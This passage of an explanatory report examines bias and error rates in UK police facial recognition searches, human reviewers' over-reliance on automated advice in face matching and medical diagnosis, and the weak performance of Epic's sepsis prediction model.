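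If the culprit has no photograph in the database, the only correct result is an empty list. Without a threshold, the software would never return an empty list, because some face is always the closest.

### Error rates at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and described the test's design in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for these volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

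In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the laboratory recorded how often the software found it, which is the search's sensitivity. In 3,914 other searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The false positive rates below are the share of these 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

| Match threshold | Sensitivity | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
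|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The averages for each ethnic group hide large differences by sex and age. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, and 5.2% for people in their twenties but 0.1% for those over 41.

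News reports said that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. The ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself. It also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio was about five to one even though false positives were far more common in both groups.

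Raising the threshold also has unequal effects. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. If the same pattern held in real cases, victims of Black offenders would lose more leads than other victims.

These figures are not everyday error rates. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The demographic mix also differs. If the national database's 19 million images were divided like recent arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women and 13 million would show white men, compared with about 30,000 of each in the test. At the same threshold, false positives could therefore be more common for everyone in daily use, and the gap between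 groups could be narrower.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

The warning of September 2024 followed an earlier one. Forces had been using an updated algorithm since 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor. The tests also found that it produced more false positives for women than for men, and that its performance varied between racial groups.

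After the laboratory's finding in 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the change significantly reduced the effect of the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave them little of use, and the decision was reversed the next month.

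The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The accompanying summary stated that the police and the Home Office had acted on the findings. It listed reissued training, updated equality assessments and a replacement algorithm, but did not mention that the police had raised the threshold and lowered it again.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using. However, the summary gives a sensitivity of over 99% "at the operational setting used by police", and in the laboratory's test only thresholds of 0.80 or lower reached 99%. This suggests that police were using a setting in the range where the test found large differences between groups. The summary does not establish the false positive rate in real searches, which could be well above or below the figures in the table.

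### What happened to the missing candidates

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a candidate from 56% to 14%. At about 25,000 searches a month, the Home Office's figure for late 2025, the number returning a candidate would fall from about 14,000 a month to about 3,500.

Those 10,500 are a mix of avoided errors and lost leads. A threshold removes everyone who scores below it, and a blurred picture of the culprit can score lower than a clear picture of a stranger. Both of the invented months below fit the reported percentages.

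| Searches per month | Clear images, few culprits on file | Poor images, many culprits on file |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: culprit among the candidates | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Higher threshold: culprit among the candidates | 3,450 | 3,400 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people | 50 | 100 |
| Correct leads lost | 550 | 5,600 |
| Searches with only wrong people avoided | 9,950 | 4,900 |

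In the first month, the police lose 550 correct leads but avoid almost 10,000 searches that could only have misled them, and few people would object to that. In the second month, they lose more than half of their correct leads, so the forces' complaint deserves much more weight.

The laboratory used clear photographs, so its test resembles the first month. Searches with real images may be closer to the second month, because poor quality affects both sides of the comparison. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a Scottish review that found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

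The Home Office could find out which month is closer to the truth without putting anyone under investigation. It could take solved crimes in which DNA or fingerprints had identified the culprit, run the original images at both thresholds, and count how often the culprit dropped off the list. It could also search the database with photos of volunteers who are not in it and count the false positives for each group.

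Measuring the value of the lost leads would be slower. Forces would have to record what the reviewer decided about each candidate, whether independent evidence later confirmed the match, and whether they would have identified the person anyway. Without that last record as a baseline, they could not assume that losing a candidate meant losing a conviction. The Scottish review asked Police Scotland for better data on how effective its searches are, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*.

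The police also had more than two options. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of correct matches and produced almost no false positives. The police could have tried an intermediate threshold on real images, or required stronger evidence before acting on low-scoring candidates. Newer software was also available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the version in use dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since.

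### The police case for the lower threshold

Police argue that the search solves serious crimes quickly. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about fourteen days without the search and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used the search on security footage and arrested him within 48 hours, and he was jailed for life. A two-week delay in such a case could mean another victim. But the study measured speed, so we can't tell from it how many culprits the police would never have found without the search.

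Their second argument is that a false candidate harms nobody if a person rejects it. A trained searcher and an investigating officer are both supposed to examine every match, and the Home Office says these checks were in place before the laboratory's report. On this view, the threshold can be low because the reviewers will discard the false matches. The argument is sound only if the reviewers can tell lookalikes apart, which the experiments on human checking address.

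The police could also point out that, according to the chiefs' council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so if false matches had often led to arrests, some would probably have come to light through complaints or lawsuits.

In 2025, the inspectorate that oversees police forces in England and Wales urged them to "fully exploit" facial recognition technology and to run a search before closing any investigation with a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

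### What a count of reported arrests leaves out

A count of zero reported wrongful arrests is limited evidence because it depends on forces recognising an arrest as wrongful, tracing it to a face search and reporting it. A person who is questioned and released may never learn that software suggested their name. The count also excludes people whom police questioned but did not arrest, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many there were.

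Several police and crime commissioners, the local politicians who hold forces to account, made a similar point. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". They also objected that the police had known of the failures for some time without telling the affected communities.

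The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known about the bias either. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Police leaders had received the warning about fourteen months earlier, and in that time no outside body that could have challenged the return to the lower threshold seems to have known about the bias.

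Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. The figures aren't enough to answer this. If most of the lost candidates were wrong matches, the forces overestimated how useful the old setting was, but if many were right, the police faced a conflict between catching offenders and protecting the people the software tends to confuse.

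### The equality duty and the Bridges ruling

Learned Hand's formula does not account for how harm is distributed between groups, but British public bodies must consider it. The *public sector equality duty*, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how a body makes its decisions, so a force can comply and still choose a policy that affects one group more than another, if it has considered the effect seriously and with an open mind.

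The Court of Appeal applied this duty to face recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. A lower court had found no breach of the equality duty, partly because the force had no reason to suspect bias when its trial began. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, either by testing it directly or by having it independently verified.

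The software's provider had refused for commercial reasons to reveal details of its training data. The judges thought the refusal understandable, but held that it did not relieve South Wales Police of its own duty. The police argued that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, and observed that people also make mistakes in identification. It did not find that the software was biased.

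Under *Bridges*, a British police force cannot defend itself by saying that it never looked for errors. The American rulings on police databases left unclear whether failing to look can itself be a fault. *Bridges* concerned live cameras, but the court's reasoning about the equality duty applies equally to searches of stored photographs.

The Home Office did much of what *Bridges* requires by commissioning the laboratory's tests. Returning to the lower threshold raises a different problem, because the decision-makers knew about the bias by then. Their documents record the reduction in bias and the loss of leads, which is some evidence that they considered the equality effects. A court would want to know how carefully they did so, and might ask whether they estimated how many of the lost candidates were correct, considered an intermediate threshold, or had any evidence that reviewers would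 catch the additional errors. Reissuing existing training would be a weak answer, since that training was already in place when the laboratory found the bias.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, about two months after the date of the zero count, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched him to footage of the burglar. Officers handcuffed him and held him for almost ten hours.

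According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, he asked the interviewing officers whether the man in the image looked anything like him, and they laughed about the lack of resemblance. Police released him without charge. Thames Valley Police apologised and said racial profiling had not influenced the arrest, according to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*.

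Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before. His solicitor, Gould (2026), says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photograph was more than four years old and that the officers who reviewed the match saw two Asian men rather than two different people. Gould is arguing his client's case, but the interviewing officers' reported reaction supports him. If they saw the difference at once, a careful comparison before the arrest should have revealed it too.

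Choudhury's arrest shows that the two human checks can fail on a match that officers later found laughable. One arrest cannot establish that the bias caused the mistake, since an unbiased system would also return some innocent people. Police have not published his score, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold would have excluded him.

Choudhury is seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. He is in a better position than most American claimants because English police must show reasonable grounds for suspicion to justify an arrest and have no equivalent of qualified immunity. The claim may still not test the threshold decision, because a breach of the public sector equality duty does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. Challenging that decision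 would normally require judicial review.

Another case reached the High Court in the same month. According to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition after a camera misidentified him. His case concerns cameras in the street, not searches of the national database.

### The inspectorate's findings and the replacement software

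The police inspectorate examined the searches at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Its findings undermine the argument that human review makes the lower threshold safe. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Searchers had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

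These failures seem to occur in a minority of cases, and the inspectors also saw value in the technology. But the chiefs' council can no longer assume that every officer follows the policy. An officer who has never learned that a match needs corroboration may be less to blame for a wrongful arrest than the force that gave him access to the results.

Use of the search has continued to grow. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face-comparison company CaraComp, the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The system may now return candidates more often than it did before the brief increase in the threshold, when the figure was 56%, but the two figures may cover different databases.

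The ICO responded with audits and advice. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called for all forces to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes. It also noted that Essex Police had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that by August the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part.

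The Home Office's main remedy is a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same set of photographs, and the Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. It was due to enter use in 2026, but the inspectors were still reporting bias in November. In the test, the old software also showed no significant difference in false positives at some settings, including 0.85 and 0.90. The replacement's value therefore depends on how many culprits it finds at its fair settings when the images are poor. If it finds too few, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold.

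No statute specifically governs that choice. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, the government said it would introduce one, along with an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to disclose a change of threshold, and the evidence for it, when they make the change.

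## Experiments on whether human checking catches the system's errors

The Home Office defended its face search partly by pointing to the trained people who review every match. Deployers in other fields also often respond to a known fault by keeping the system and telling staff to check its output. This is reasonable only if staff can reject the system's wrong advice without also rejecting much of its right advice. Researchers have measured how often people succeed at both.

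### How researchers measure reliance

When a nurse agrees with her software, an observer cannot tell whether she followed it or reached the same view on her own. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice, and ask again. When only the first answer or the advice is right, there are four possible outcomes: a person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, gives up a right answer for wrong advice, replaces a wrong answer with right advice, or keeps a wrong answer despite right advice. This scheme comes from Schemmer and colleagues. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a small experiment on diagnosing diseases.

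Suppose that a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in this way:

| First answer | Advice | Final decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rightly keeps her answer | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrongly switches | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Rightly switches | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrongly keeps her answer | 12 |
| Right | Right | Keeps her answer | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps her answer | 5 |

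She gave up a right answer in six of the ten cases where she could have, so her over-reliance rate is 60%. Her under-reliance rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The 60 decisions in which she and the system agreed count towards neither rate.

She was right 65 times alone and 77 times with the system's advice, but the system alone was right 85 times. She corrected only 4 of its 15 errors.

If a warning makes her more sceptical, she might wrongly switch three times instead of six and wrongly keep her answer 18 times instead of 12. Her over-reliance rate would halve, but her correct answers would fall from 77 to 74. Reporting only the drop in over-reliance would leave out this loss of accuracy. The warning might still be worth giving if wrongly switching does much more harm than wrongly keeping her answer, as when a switch leads to a false arrest.

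Some experiments don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance simply as accepting wrong advice. By that definition, the person in the table over-relied in 11 of 15 cases (73%), including the five in which she had already made the same mistake.

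### Doctors who received wrong advice

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who were better prepared than most. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors. The researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions, and those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

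Part of that gap may come from missing good advice rather than trusting bad advice, since even a doctor who spotted every planted mistake would have lacked the useful suggestion her counterparts received. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course made them less likely to accept wrong advice, or right advice. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

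The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and nobody warned the radiologists. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

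Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The run of ten good suggestions also matters, because it gave readers reason to trust the system. Users of a hospital system that works well for months have the same reason to trust it, over a much longer period.

### Reviewers of face matches

British police argued that a low match threshold is safe because reviewers discard the false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues came close to testing this argument in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of clear photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each volunteer saw nine false matches from one of four commercial algorithms and three true matches. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decision, so the experiment measured their ability to compare faces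 without any automation bias.

The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the most lenient band, where thresholds wrongly match between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21% in the strictest band, where thresholds wrongly match between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs. They accepted only 67% of the true matches, with "not sure" counted as a rejection.

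A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves the close lookalikes, so reviewers catch a smaller share of what remains. But it also leaves far fewer false matches to review. Of 10 million comparisons between strangers, about 9,000 would fall in the lenient band and 90 in the strictest. At the volunteers' rates, reviewers would accept about 765 of the 9,000 and 19 of the 90. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band. Even so, the police are only partly right, because although reviewers would discard most of the extra false matches that a lenient threshold lets in, the rest would still greatly outnumber the errors under a strict one.

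Real searches are probably harder to review than those in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect larger databases to contain closer lookalikes, and images from security cameras are usually worse than the ones they used. They also found that volunteers accepted nearly twice the share of false matches from one of the four algorithms as from another, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force that replaces its software should therefore test its reviewers on the new software's mistakes, because they may be harder to spot.

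The experiment also helps explain why telling reviewers to be careful may achieve little. Psychologists separate how well a person can distinguish matches from non-matches, called *d′*, from how readily she says "match". The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true matches she accepts, F is the share of false matches she accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the strictest band, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.21) is −0.81, so d′ is about 1.25. If a warning made the volunteers more cautious without making them better at comparing faces, d′ would stay the same. Cutting their acceptance of false matches from 21% to 10% would then cut their acceptance of true matches from 67% to about 49%.

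Reviewers of a police facial recognition search often choose from a list, which may be more dangerous. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a surveillance image with three similar-looking and presumably innocent men. Although "none of them" was an option, 110 (74%) picked one of the men. The researchers had given each man a random confidence score, and people thought the man with the highest score looked most like the culprit. But they did not pick him more often than the others, so hiding the scores would probably not have prevented most of these mistakes.

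### Warnings and disclosed error rates

If people trust a system too much, an obvious remedy is to tell them how often it is wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tried this with 94 people, nearly all of them in Germany, who judged 192 pairs of faces. They had no advice for a quarter of the pairs. For the rest, they saw decisions from the same system, which was right about 93% of the time but was labelled on screen as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The 70% label was in effect a false warning that the system was often wrong.

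The warning made participants less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the 95% label, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.83 when the advice was right and by about 1.44 when it was wrong. For a typical participant and pair of faces, these changes imply that correct answers fell from about 95% to 94% with right advice and rose from about 73% to 79% with wrong advice.

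With those figures, the warning increases the total number of correct answers only if the system is wrong more than about one time in eight. This system was wrong about one time in fourteen, and overall performance did not differ significantly between the two labels. Listing the accuracy as "unknown" may have worked better than either number. It also reduced the harm from wrong advice, with no significant loss when the advice was right.

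Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told 129 people a system's true accuracy, which was 92.3%. Participants judged each pair of faces, saw the system's decision, and judged again. Their second judgments were more accurate than their first on average, but less accurate when the system was wrong. Since everyone received the figure, the experiment cannot show whether disclosure changed how often people accepted right or wrong advice. It does show that people who know how often a system is wrong still struggle to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

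People may use a system's advice even when told to ignore it. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore the on-screen advice. They were still more accurate when the advice was right, so they had evidently used it.

A warning about a particular output is more likely to work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence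 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the score combines the cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians rejected more of the errors or whether they also rejected some good recommendations. It also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light seems more likely to be the cause, because it showed physicians where to look. It would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

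The wider evidence on such remedies is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and classed the interventions' effect as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six.

### Abandoning a system after seeing it err

People can also reject a system that is better than they are. This is called *algorithm aversion*, a term that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In five experiments, Dietvorst and his colleagues asked people to stake their earnings on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes. They were less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even if they had also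 seen it beat the human forecaster.

The finding complicates the case for publicising errors, because a hospital that drops its software after one notorious miss may return to a method that misses more patients. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That makes human review attractive to anyone who wants staff to accept a system, whether or not the adjustments improve decisions.

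According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

People can overrule a system's correct advice without having seen it make a mistake. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave 110 people advice from a system that made no errors on the test, and told them that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Anyone who always followed the advice would have scored 100%, but participants frequently overruled it and nobody achieved that score.

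Mueller and colleagues describe experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which participants missed a system's errors and also overturned many of its correct decisions. It would therefore be wrong to divide people into the too trusting and the too sceptical and give each group the opposite advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people with more trust in automation gained more from a face-matching system, but trusting a system more does not help people recognise when to reject its decisions.

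### What would make checking effective

A checker needs evidence that the system did not supply, such as the licence plate that Sergeant Kim could have read. A reviewer who looks again at the same two faces has no such evidence, and is usually worse than the system at comparing them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, and warns that explanations of the output do not reliably help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians were 61.7% accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

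Some errors can't be found by checking the system's output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, distinguishes mistakes in a document, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the software missed. A lawyer can find the missing precedent only by doing the research again. Similarly, the nurse in the hypothetical ward can find a patient the system missed only by assessing the patients who have no alert.

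Checking also takes time. Hua and colleagues showed participants faces for two, five or ten seconds, and the system's advice improved their accuracy most at two seconds. Participants could not look at the faces again once they saw the advice. That made checking harder than in a desk review, but perhaps no harder than on a busy ward, where the nurse has moved on to another patient. A deployer that requires more checks without adding staff may only make each check shorter.

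The checker must also be free to disagree. Participants in these experiments lose little or nothing by overruling the system, but an employee whose manager presses her to follow a prediction may risk her job by rejecting it. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how often staff would act on their doubts.

Feedback can help people learn which outputs to doubt, but only if it includes the failures. Fysh and Bindemann gave participants feedback on a round in which all the advice was right. The participants then relied on the advice more and made more errors when it was later wrong. At work, people often get no feedback on failures, because a patient whom the software missed may collapse on another ward.

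A deployer can supply some of this evidence by planting known errors. Airport X-ray machines, for example, insert fictional images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether screeners notice. A police force could mix known lookalikes and known true matches into its reviewers' work and calculate both rates described earlier. If it has relied on human review for years without doing this, it has little basis for saying the review works.

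### How far the results apply at work

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. This matters less for face matching, because Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, although specialist facial examiners did much better. Job titles and years of experience are therefore weak evidence that someone can check a match. Experience did reduce the damage among radiologists, so the novice results should not be applied unchanged to every profession.

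Working professionals have advantages over volunteers because they can order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt somebody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This is some evidence that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how many errors they would have caught.

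Errors are also rarer at work than in most experiments, which makes them harder to catch. Mueller and colleagues report that people in an earlier face-matching study missed about 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only a tenth were. The planted errors in the physician and radiologist experiments were also frequent, so staff who meet one wrong output in several hundred may be less alert than the participants were. Improving the software can therefore make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

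## A hospital sepsis alert that performed worse than its maker reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but the first signs fit many milder illnesses. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want software that detects sepsis before their staff do.

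In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover more than half of American patients, released a sepsis alert called the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Hospitals using the model then had notice of a problem and had to decide whether using it was still better than having no alert.

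### From patient record to alert

The first version of the model is a logistic regression. It gives each item in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. These items include antibiotic orders, which turned out to be important. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

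### The 2021 Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations (7%). The model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The other figures follow by subtraction:

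| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. The positive predictive value was 843 out of 6,971, or 12.1%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The overall chance of sepsis was 6.6%, and it was still 5.4% for patients without an alert, so the absence of an alert should not have reassured anyone.

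The researchers' main measure was the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The measure covers every possible threshold and does not depend on how common sepsis is, so even a model with a high figure can produce mostly false alerts when few patients have it.

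### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports the company's argument that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false positives. This is a fair point about the 6,128 false alerts, but a higher threshold would not have caught any of the 1,709 patients the model missed, and could have missed more. Michigan's threshold was also within the range that Epic recommended.

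Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

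Both sets of figures can therefore be accurate. But a hospital that wants to find overlooked patients learns little from how well a model predicts the cases its doctors have already noticed. A careful hospital could have asked Epic how it defined a sepsis case before relying on the higher figure.

### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicions

Kamran and colleagues tested the same version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, to see whether high scores came before or after clinicians suspected it. They counted suspicion as starting with the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

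| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients with alerts were about as likely to have sepsis as patients in general, so the alert added no information. This is probably because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders then raise the model's score.

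Records also contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model and probably explains part of the drop. The researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its figure also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. An alert that arrives after a blood test could still be useful if it prompts a hesitant doctor to act sooner.

Other hospitals got similar results. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas and found that the median alert came at the onset of sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 studies of several Epic tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average area under the curve was 0.65, significantly lower than Epic's own estimate,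 according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

### What is known about version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned copies on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, while version 1 ran unseen in the background. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1.

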